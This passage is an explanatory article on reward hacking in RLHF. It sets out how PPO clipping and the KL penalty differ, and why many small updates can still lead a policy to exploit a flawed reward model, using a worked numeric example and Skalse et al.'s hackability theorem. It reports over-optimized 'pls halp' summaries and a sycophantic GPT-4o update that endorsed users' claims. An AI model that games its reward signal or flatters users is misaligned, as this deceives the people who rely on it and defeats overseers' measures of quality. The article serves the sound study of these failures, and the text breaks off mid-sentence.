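# Reward hacking under PPO-based RLHF: why limiting policy updates does not stop a model from exploiting its reward model

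## How RLHF uses PPO, and the two limits it places on the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will choose. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. Researchers at OpenAI developed the method for text between 2019 and 2022, first for summaries and short story continuations and later for general instructions.

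The reinforcement learning stage has usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that limits how much a model changes in one update. This limit keeps training stable, but models can still learn to get high scores for answers that people find bad. RLHF systems therefore commonly add a second limit, a penalty for moving away from the model that training began with. The two are easy to confuse because both keep the model close to an earlier version of itself.

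### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

The pipeline starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. To build OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step and hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The fine-tuned model is the starting model for reinforcement learning.

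Next, people compare answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a person can much more easily say which of two answers is better than write an ideal one. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labels are noisy, with two labelers agreeing about 73% of the time.

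Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, not whether the different name, the greater length or the careful tone led to it.

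To turn such choices into scores, RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It takes the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, given prompt $x$, to depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. The reward model $r$ trains by minimizing the average, over all the recorded comparisons, of

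$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose. If the reward model already puts the chosen answer one point ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.31; if it puts the chosen answer one point behind, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores accordingly. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score has no absolute meaning. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the human demonstrations averaged zero.

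The reward model is usually a fine-tuned language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. It can be much smaller than the model whose outputs it scores. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters for language models of up to 175 billion, because training larger reward models could be unstable. They also split their labelers into groups and trained reward models on data from all but one group. These models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labelers in the excluded group 69.6% of the time.

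Some of the remaining error is random and might average out, but some is systematic. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to make small edits that improved a summary, then tested whether their reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of human judges preferred the edit (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The reward model was biased towards longer summaries, and training a language model against such a score encourages it to write longer ones.

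### Reinforcement learning on the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model is called a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A policy asked to name a colour might answer "blue" with probability 0.5 and "red" with probability 0.5, and training shifts those probabilities. Each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score from the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this stage, so the reward model's scores take the place of human judgments.

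To estimate how much each part of a response contributes to the score, PPO trains a value network, which predicts the final score from a partly written response. A token's advantage is how much the predicted score rises when that token is added. Suppose the predicted score of a half-written summary is 1.0, and after one more word it is 1.4. That word has an advantage of about +0.4, and training should make it more likely at that point in the summary. A word that lowers the predicted score has a negative advantage.

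The probability ratio is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the sample. If some gradient steps raise a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.25, the ratio is 1.25.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares whole distributions instead of single tokens. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities, over responses drawn from the first of them:

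$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If training moves the colour-naming policy from 50/50 to 90% "blue", the divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Swapping the old and new policies in the formula changes the result to about 0.51 nats.

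### PPO's clipped objective

Sampling responses from a large model is slow, so PPO uses each batch more than once. The policy writes a batch, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm then makes several passes of gradient ascent over the same samples. After the first step, though, the policy has already changed, and the samples come from a policy that no longer quite exists. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps on one batch, with nothing to hold them back, often led to "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy was this objective, which training maximizes:

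$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio of token $t$, $\hat{A}_t$ is its estimated advantage, $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the batch. The first term inside the minimum is the plain objective, which makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In the second term, the clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$ and any below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. With the authors' suggested $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The minimum keeps whichever term is less favourable.

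For example, if a token has advantage +1 and its ratio has reached 1.5, the plain term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The objective uses the smaller value, 1.2, and would do so at any higher ratio, so raising the ratio further doesn't improve it. Likewise, if a token has advantage −1 and its ratio has fallen to 0.5, lowering the ratio further doesn't improve the objective.

But if a token with advantage −1 has become more likely, with a ratio of 1.5, perhaps as a side effect of changes elsewhere, the plain term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability back down. Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability further in the favoured direction, but it does not forbid the change, and it leaves corrections at full strength.

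Clipping is based on the idea of a trust region, the neighbourhood of the current policy in which estimates made from its samples remain reliable. An earlier algorithm, TRPO, enforced such a region with an explicit constraint. Clipping approximates that constraint without TRPO's compute-intensive second-order calculations, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

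Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon$ at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random. These results are good evidence that clipping prevents ruinous updates, but they have no bearing on exploitation of a learned reward model, since the tasks came with their own reward and involved no human comparisons.

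At the end of each round, the updated policy becomes the new "old" policy, and every ratio starts again from 1. Stiennon and colleagues ran PPO for a million episodes, in batches of 512 for their smaller model and 256 for the larger, with four passes over each batch. That comes to roughly 2,000 rounds for the smaller model and 3,900 for the larger, and the reference point for clipping is reset in each round.

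### The KL penalty

The second limit acts on the reward. Before PPO sees the reward model's score, the training code subtracts an amount that depends on how far the policy has moved from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their main runs. At that value, a response that is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model loses 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23 points. A response that is one-tenth as likely gains about 0.12. Because the responses come from the policy itself, the average log-ratio is the KL divergence defined above. The average deduction is therefore $\beta$ times that divergence, which is why it is called a KL penalty.

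In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used this penalized reward and gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's output, whereas maximizing reward alone would favour a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid, since a reward model trained on ordinary text has no basis for scoring strange text. The third reason was specific to their story continuations. People were asked to judge only the style, so the reward model didn't cover coherence or relevance, and the team relied on the penalty to preserve both by keeping the policy close to the starting model.

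Three years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the deduction at each token "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Their system already used PPO's clipping, so they evidently did not expect clipping to reduce overoptimization.

### What each limit compares

| | Clipping | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | The policy that wrote the current batch | The starting model |
| When the reference changes | After every round of updates | Never during the run |
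| How it acts | Removes the gain from moving a sampled token's probability past a set ratio | Deducts from the reward in proportion to the log-ratio |
| What its designers wanted to protect | Estimates made from the batch's samples | The validity of the reward model's scores, and variety in the responses |

The term "KL penalty" can refer to either of two limits. Schulman and colleagues used it for a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty on KL divergence from the old policy. That penalty belongs in the table's first column. In RLHF, the term nearly always means a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model.

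The two limits interact, because a policy that takes small steps also moves away from its starting model more slowly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that PPO has this indirect effect when the implementation is well tuned. Clipping slows this movement but doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually go, because it has no term that refers to the starting model.

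*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without the value network. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The GRPO objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) combines both limits, clipping against the old policy and subtracting a KL penalty relative to a fixed reference model.

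Developers can also keep the clipping and drop the KL term, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does when training models to use tools in mathematics. Its reward comes from a rule-based check of the answer, so there isn't the same concern about the model straying beyond the range where a learned reward model is reliable.

### When the score and the quality part

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could optimize against a reward model before its scores stopped being meaningful. The task was to summarize Reddit posts. They used PPO to train a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying only the strength of the KL penalty. Then they asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with ones written by people.

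The summaries improved with light optimization, but with more, the labelers' preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human judgement. The paper includes samples from over-optimized policies. The summary of a post about a landlord who had left a broken fridge unrepaired for a month began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" A post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics produced "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Whatever the post was about, the same misspellings recur, along with the phrase "negatively effecting" and a closing plea like "pls halp". The paper notes that the summaries still gave the rough gist.

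The policy had found a style that the reward model scored highly but that no labeler would have chosen. The comparisons probably couldn't have ruled this style out, because the reward model had trained on a fairly narrow range of summaries. Simple formulas can be over-optimized too. When the team optimized ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the learned reward model.

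The true reward is what the score is meant to measure, in this case the quality of the summary. The proxy reward is the number that training maximizes, usually the reward model's output. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, without a matching gain in true reward. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

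The last two terms are worth distinguishing because hacking can begin before quality declines. For example, if half of a rise in score comes from better content and half from padding, the model is already exploiting the reward model even though its summaries are still improving. Usage varies, however, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats the two terms as synonyms.

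Overoptimization also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert stresses that an over-optimized policy gets better at the proxy on new prompts as well as old ones. Scoring the policy's responses to held-out prompts with the same reward model will therefore not reveal the problem.

Lambert's main example is an update to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, that OpenAI shipped on 25 April 2025. Its training had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings through a reward model. The updated model endorsed almost anything, including one user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Before release, the new version had done well on benchmarks and trial users had preferred it. Some expert testers had said that it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, the habit of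 telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew the update on 28 April.

Measuring the gap between proxy and true reward takes many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for the true reward, with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimize a policy against a proxy and check its gold score at any point. The design's obvious weakness is that the gold model has errors of its own, so people might still dislike the responses of a policy with a perfect gold score. The design does cleanly measure how a proxy fails relative to the source of its labels. Aouad and colleagues used the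 same design in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxies with both PPO and best-of-n. Best-of-n draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so it changes no weights. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

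Both methods produced overoptimization. The researchers set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all of the PPO runs, so PPO's own limit on each update was the only one in force. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

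## Why many small updates can still end in exploitation

In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the gold score fell even though PPO limited every update. The limit was working as designed. It derives from a theorem about safely improving a policy's expected reward, whatever that reward measures. If the reward is flawed, the theorem still holds, and the policy improves by the flawed measure. These improvements accumulate, so limiting each update doesn't limit their total.

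### The policy improvement bound

The theorem belongs to TRPO, PPO's predecessor. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, wanted to predict how well a new policy would do from samples that an old policy had produced. The natural estimate takes the advantages measured under the old policy and averages them using the new policy's probabilities. This estimate has a blind spot. A model that changes how it opens a summary will then have to continue from different openings, and the old samples contain few continuations of those. The bound caps the damage this can do:

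$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; L_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi) \;-\; C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the new policy's return, meaning its average total reward, and $L_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi)$ is the estimate of that return from the old samples. A state $s$ is the situation in which the policy chooses its next action, which for a language model is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The maximum is reached at the state where the two policies differ most. $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

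Suppose each update chooses the policy that maximizes the right-hand side. The old policy is always an option, and for it the estimate is exact and the divergence is zero, so the right-hand side equals the old return. The maximum is therefore at least the old return, and the new policy's return is at least that maximum. So the return never falls from one update to the next, provided that the advantages are exact.

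In practice, nobody takes steps this small. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, $C$ is about 39,600 times the largest advantage, so a divergence of 0.0001 nats in a single state incurs a penalty of about four times that advantage. TRPO instead sets a fixed limit on the average divergence. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows that such a limit still bounds how much a single step can reduce the return, and that this bound depends on the size of the limit.

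Language models need a different version, because their training usually applies no discount and $C$ becomes infinite when $\gamma$ is 1. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) derives one for responses of at most $T$ tokens. It subtracts $2\xi T(T-1)D^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $D$ is the largest change in the next-token distribution at any point in a response (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability). For 200-token responses and rewards between −1 and 1, this term is 79,600 times $D^2$, so it stays below 0.1 only if $D$ is below about 0.0011. PPO's clipping doesn't enforce a limit this strict. It depends only on the probability ratio of the sampled token, which Qi and colleagues call a noisy single-sample estimate of the change in the whole distribution.

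Real PPO runs therefore have the bound as a motivation more than as a guarantee. But suppose that it held exactly and that every update improved the return. The return in question is the average of whatever reward the algorithm receives. The advantages come from that reward too, and so does $A_{\max}$. When a reward model supplies the scores, the theorem guarantees steady improvement in the reward model's average score. (The 2015 paper does call $J$ the "true objective", but only to distinguish it from the estimate $L_{\mathrm{old}}$.)

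The size of the permitted step also doesn't depend on how good the reward is. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same bound to train language models on checkable tasks, and the constant there depends only on the range of the reward. A good reward model and a bad one would therefore get the same constant if their scores spanned the same range.

Write $e(y)$ for the reward model's error on response $y$, its score minus the true reward. Then

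$$J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi) = J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,e(y)\,]$$

The bound concerns the first term on the right. The second term is the average error on the responses the policy now generates, and the policy can raise its proxy reward by raising this average.

Limiting each update reduces the error that comes from evaluating a new policy on an old policy's samples. This error grows as the new policy moves away from the old one, and sampling a fresh batch removes it. A fresh batch does not correct the reward model's error $e(y)$, because the same reward model scores the new responses and makes the same mistakes. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) likewise treat the KL penalty, rather than clipping, as the means of limiting reward hacking.

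If an update barely changes the policy's probabilities, it also barely changes the average of any bounded quantity, including the true reward. Exploitation therefore can't appear suddenly in one small update, but it can still develop gradually over many.

### How the updates compound

The algebra is simplest with a penalty in place of clipping. Suppose that each update picks the policy that maximizes

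$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}})$$

for a given prompt. Here $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the previous policy, not from the starting model. Define a candidate policy by

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ gives $\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Putting that into the objective turns it into

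$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second reaches its best value, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best single step multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizes. With $\beta$ at 20, if one response scores one point higher than another, the step raises the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 5%.

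The next update does the same to the result, and multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $k$ updates,

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y)\,e^{kr(y)/\beta}$$

A single optimization with a penalty of $\beta/k$ on divergence from the starting model would produce the same policy. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this equivalence for an algorithm that takes exact steps of this kind. Every update applies the full penalty $\beta$ to divergence from the previous policy, but the effective penalty on divergence from the starting model shrinks with each update.

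With $\beta = 100$, one update barely changes the policy. After 2,000 updates, about as many rounds as Stiennon and colleagues' smaller model went through, the effective penalty is 0.05, and after 4,000 it is 0.025. If training continues indefinitely, the effective penalty goes to zero and the policy puts all its probability on whichever response the reward model scores highest.

PPO doesn't compute this step exactly, but the same rule can also be derived from the natural policy gradient instead of from a penalty. The natural policy gradient is a form of gradient ascent that measures step size by how much the policy's probabilities change. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, when every action in every state has its own parameter, the natural policy gradient update multiplies each action's old probability by the exponential of its scaled advantage. For whole responses,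 the advantage is the score minus the policy's average score on that prompt, and renormalizing the probabilities cancels the average. TRPO's update is close to a natural policy gradient update when the steps are small, according to *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022).

*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the formula for repeated updates to a policy that chooses actions in sequence, as a language model chooses tokens. The exponent in this formula is a sum of the action values from every round, which change as the policy changes. The sum keeps growing, while the starting policy remains a fixed factor.

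A neural network shares its parameters across all prompts and tokens, so its path will differ from the formula's. TRPO also measures KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the old policy to the new one. This difference in direction matters little. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* notes that the improvement guarantee holds in either direction, and the two values are nearly equal for small steps.

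### An example with three responses

Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt. The ordinary response is a passable summary, the good one is a better summary, and the exploiting one is written in a style that the reward model happens to score very highly, like the "pls halp" summaries in the last section.

| | Starting probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
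| Good | 0.299 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploiting | 0.001 | 3 | −1 |

The reward model scores the first two responses correctly but is off by four points on the third, which the starting policy produces once in a thousand samples. Under that policy, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.96, so a developer who checked the reward model on the policy's samples would probably conclude that it was accurate.

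Each update multiplies the probabilities by $e^{0.05r}$ and renormalizes, which corresponds to $\beta = 20$. In the first update, the three probabilities become 0.700, 0.299 × 1.051 and 0.001 × 1.162 before renormalization. Dividing by their sum, 1.0155, gives 0.6893, 0.3095 and 0.0011. The ratios of new to old probabilities are 0.985, 1.035 and 1.144. Over the whole run, every ratio stays between 0.86 and 1.17, which is within PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping never takes effect.

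| Updates | Ordinary | Good | Exploiting | Proxy reward | True reward | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.457 | 0.530 | 0.013 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.304 | 0.643 | 0.053 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.211 | 0.667 | 0.122 | 1.03 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 60 | 0.047 | 0.406 | 0.547 | 2.05 | −0.14 | 3.45 |
| 80 | 0.004 | 0.091 | 0.905 | 2.81 | −0.81 | 6.04 |

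The true reward rises for the first 32 updates because most of the probability that leaves the ordinary response goes to the good one. The exploiting response is growing proportionally faster the whole time, but from such a low probability that it hardly affects the average true reward. After update 32, its growth lowers the true reward more than the good response's growth raises it. By update 50 the true reward is back where it started, and at update 58 the exploiting response becomes the most likely of the three.

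No single update looks alarming. True reward never falls by as much as 0.05 in one update, and the proxy reward rises every time. The KL divergence between consecutive policies is at most 0.0015 nats. These 80 divergences add up to about 0.06 nats, but the final policy is 6.04 nats from the initial one, roughly a hundred times as far. For small movements, KL divergence grows approximately with the square of the distance moved, so repeated updates in the same direction take the policy much further than the individual divergences suggest.

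If the same 80 updates use the true reward instead of the proxy, the good response ends with a probability of 0.96 and the exploiting one practically disappears. The true reward rises to 0.96 without ever falling. Both runs use the same update rule and step size, and differ only in the score of one rare response.

The turn at update 32 follows from the rate at which each reward changes along this path. The proxy reward rises at a rate equal to its variance under the current policy, as Shu and colleagues note. A variance can't be negative, so the proxy reward can't fall. The true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward under the same policy, so it rises as long as higher-scoring responses tend to be better ones among those the policy now writes. The correlation was 0.96 for the starting policy's responses. Training changed the mix of responses until the correlation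 reached zero and then turned negative, even though the reward model stayed the same.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compares the best policies for a proxy reward and for the true reward under the same KL penalty. The harm depends on the ratio of the reward model's error to the penalty, through an exponential. Since $k$ updates shrink the effective penalty to $\beta/k$, they multiply the exponent by $k$. In the example, the error on the exploiting response is 4. After 20 updates the effective penalty is 1, and the odds of the exploiting response relative to the ordinary one are $e^4$, or about 55, times what they would be after training on the true reward. After 80 updates the effective penalty is 0.25 and the factor is $e^{16}$, or nearly nine million.

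All this depends on the reference point moving with the policy. He and colleagues analyse a penalty that splits its weight, with a share $\alpha$ on divergence from the starting model and the rest on divergence from the current policy. When their solution is applied repeatedly, the exponent settles at $r/(\alpha\beta)$ instead of growing without limit. If 5% of the penalty in the example referred to the starting model, the policy would settle at the row for 20 updates, with a true reward of 0.52, however long training continued. At 1.25% it would settle at the row for 80 updates. A fixed reference point therefore limits how far the policy moves, but does not guarantee that it settles on a good policy. Periodically resetting the reference point to the current policy should bring the compounding back, but Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates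 Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such resets do better than this derivation predicts.

### Why almost every imperfect reward can be exploited

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines how common safe proxies are, which bears on whether a reasonably good reward model would also have a response like the one in the example for training to find. The paper defines two reward functions as hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable, and raising the average of one can never lower the average of the other.

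They prove that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A proxy that simplifies the true reward or gets a small detail wrong is therefore hackable unless it still ranks all policies as the true reward does.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. Suppose the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. As long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random, this incomplete proxy reward is safe, because raising it never lowers the true reward. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner gets one point instead of two.

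The safe version stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time. The first has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. The second has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5, so the two rewards rank the policies differently. Language models also have random policies, because they sample their words.

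The theorem relies on expected reward being a weighted sum, with the policy's probabilities as the weights. If two reward functions score the responses to a prompt differently, by more than a shift or a change of scale, then some small transfer of probability between responses raises one expected reward and lowers the other. Any policy that gives every response some probability can make such a transfer. In the three-response example, each 0.001 of probability moved from the good response to the exploiting one raises the proxy reward by 0.002 and lowers the true reward by 0.002. The policy could make this move from the first update.

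This is why restricting the policies doesn't easily restore safety. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds when the policies are limited to those with nearly the best possible proxy reward, or to those that are nearly deterministic. It applies to any set with "volume" in the space of policies, including the policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model and those within PPO's trust region. A smaller region reduces how much true reward a policy can lose inside it, but some changes within the region still raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They find that a safe and useful proxy, meaning one that isn't equivalent to the true reward, is guaranteed to exist only when the number of policies is finite.

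The definition is very demanding, and the paper itself calls it "arguably too strict". It counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, even if training would never produce either policy. In the paper's example, an agent that learns to wash dishes could have solved climate change instead and received a low dishwashing score, but this isn't a practical concern. The proofs also cover only finite environments. The theorem doesn't describe the path that training takes, so a hackable reward may never be hacked. The compounding argument does describe a path, but it requires an exploitable response to exist, and the theorem makes it hard to hope that none does.

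*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer would worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than that base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 one. With the starting model as the base policy, the three-response example meets the 2024 definition from update 51 onwards. Between updates 33 and 50, the true reward is falling but still no worse than at the start, so the policy is not yet reward hacking under this definition.

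### What the argument assumes

The derivation uses the same reward model for every update. If developers retrain the reward model during the run, each round adds its own scores to the exponent. An error then builds up only until retraining corrects it, and the corrected scores begin to offset what has built up.

Training must also continue for long enough. The exploiting response overtakes the good one after

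$$k = \frac{\beta\,\log(p_{\mathrm{good}}/p_{\mathrm{exploit}})}{r_{\mathrm{exploit}} - r_{\mathrm{good}}}$$

updates, where the $p$'s are starting probabilities. In the example that is 20 × 5.70 / 2, or 57. A developer who stopped at update 32 would have the best policy on the path, but the proxy reward gives no sign that update 32 is special. Measured curves of true reward often have this shape, although the example can't predict where a real one will peak.

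The starting probability enters the formula only through its logarithm, so rarity gives limited protection. If the exploiting response started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would overtake the good response after 126 updates instead of 57.

That calculation assumes that each update applies to every response, but PPO learns only from responses that the policy generates. A response with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 40% chance of appearing in a batch of 512. A one-in-a-million response would appear about once in a million episodes at its starting rate, and one appearance might not be enough to establish it. Shu and colleagues point out that a response with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

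They also prove that drawing new samples after each update makes a rare, high-scoring response more likely to appear than drawing the same total number from the starting model. They present this as a benefit for finding correct answers to hard problems. But the proof relies only on a gap in reward, so it applies equally to a response that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

Exploits in text are probably easier to reach than the calculation for a single rare response suggests. The over-optimized summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment combined several small habits. If each habit slightly raises the reward model's score, the policy can learn them one at a time from samples that are only slightly unusual, without first having to produce them all together by chance.

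Finally, the derivation assumes that each update gains as much proxy reward as possible for its KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO gained substantially less reward than the theoretical maximum on summarization and safety tasks, at every KL divergence they tested. Real policies therefore move further from the starting model for the same gain in proxy reward, so the 57 updates and 6 nats are not forecasts for an actual run.

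## Whether a stricter limit on each update would help

Researchers have developed better trust regions than PPO's clipping. These make training more stable and often faster, but so far there is little sign that they stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward. This evidence is needed because the updates in the three-response example were smaller and better controlled than PPO's. The example therefore cannot rule out that models exploit their reward models under PPO because clipping does not reliably keep each policy close to the previous one.

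### What clipping leaves unbounded

Once a token's ratio passes the limit, clipping removes that token's own contribution to the gradient, but other tokens can still move the ratio because they all share the network's parameters. A step that makes one token more likely can also raise the probability of a similar token in another response. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved that a small step pushes a clipped ratio further past the limit whenever the batch's overall gradient points that way. They found this condition in 25% to 45% of a million samples from benchmark tasks, depending on the task. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task, although the upper limit was 1.2.

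A ratio that stays in range doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence either, because the ratio describes only the sampled action. Suppose a policy answers "blue" with probability 0.5, "red" with 0.3 and "green" with 0.2, and the sampled answer is "blue". An update leaves "blue" at 0.5 and moves almost all of the probability of "red" to "green". The ratio for "blue" is 1. But if the probability of "red" has fallen to one in a million, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is 3.6 nats, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

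Wang and colleagues proved the same for policies that draw a number from a Gaussian (a bell curve), such as the force to apply at a robot's joint. Narrowing the curve raises its peak. If the update also shifts the curve sideways, the sampled number falls on the slope, where the density can be the same as before the update. The ratio is again 1, while the KL divergence goes to infinity as the curve narrows.

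Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, replied that TRPO's guarantee actually rests on total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability and can't exceed 1. In the colour example it is 0.3. They proved that if every action's ratio lies between $M_1$ and $M_2$, with $M_1 < 1 < M_2$, then

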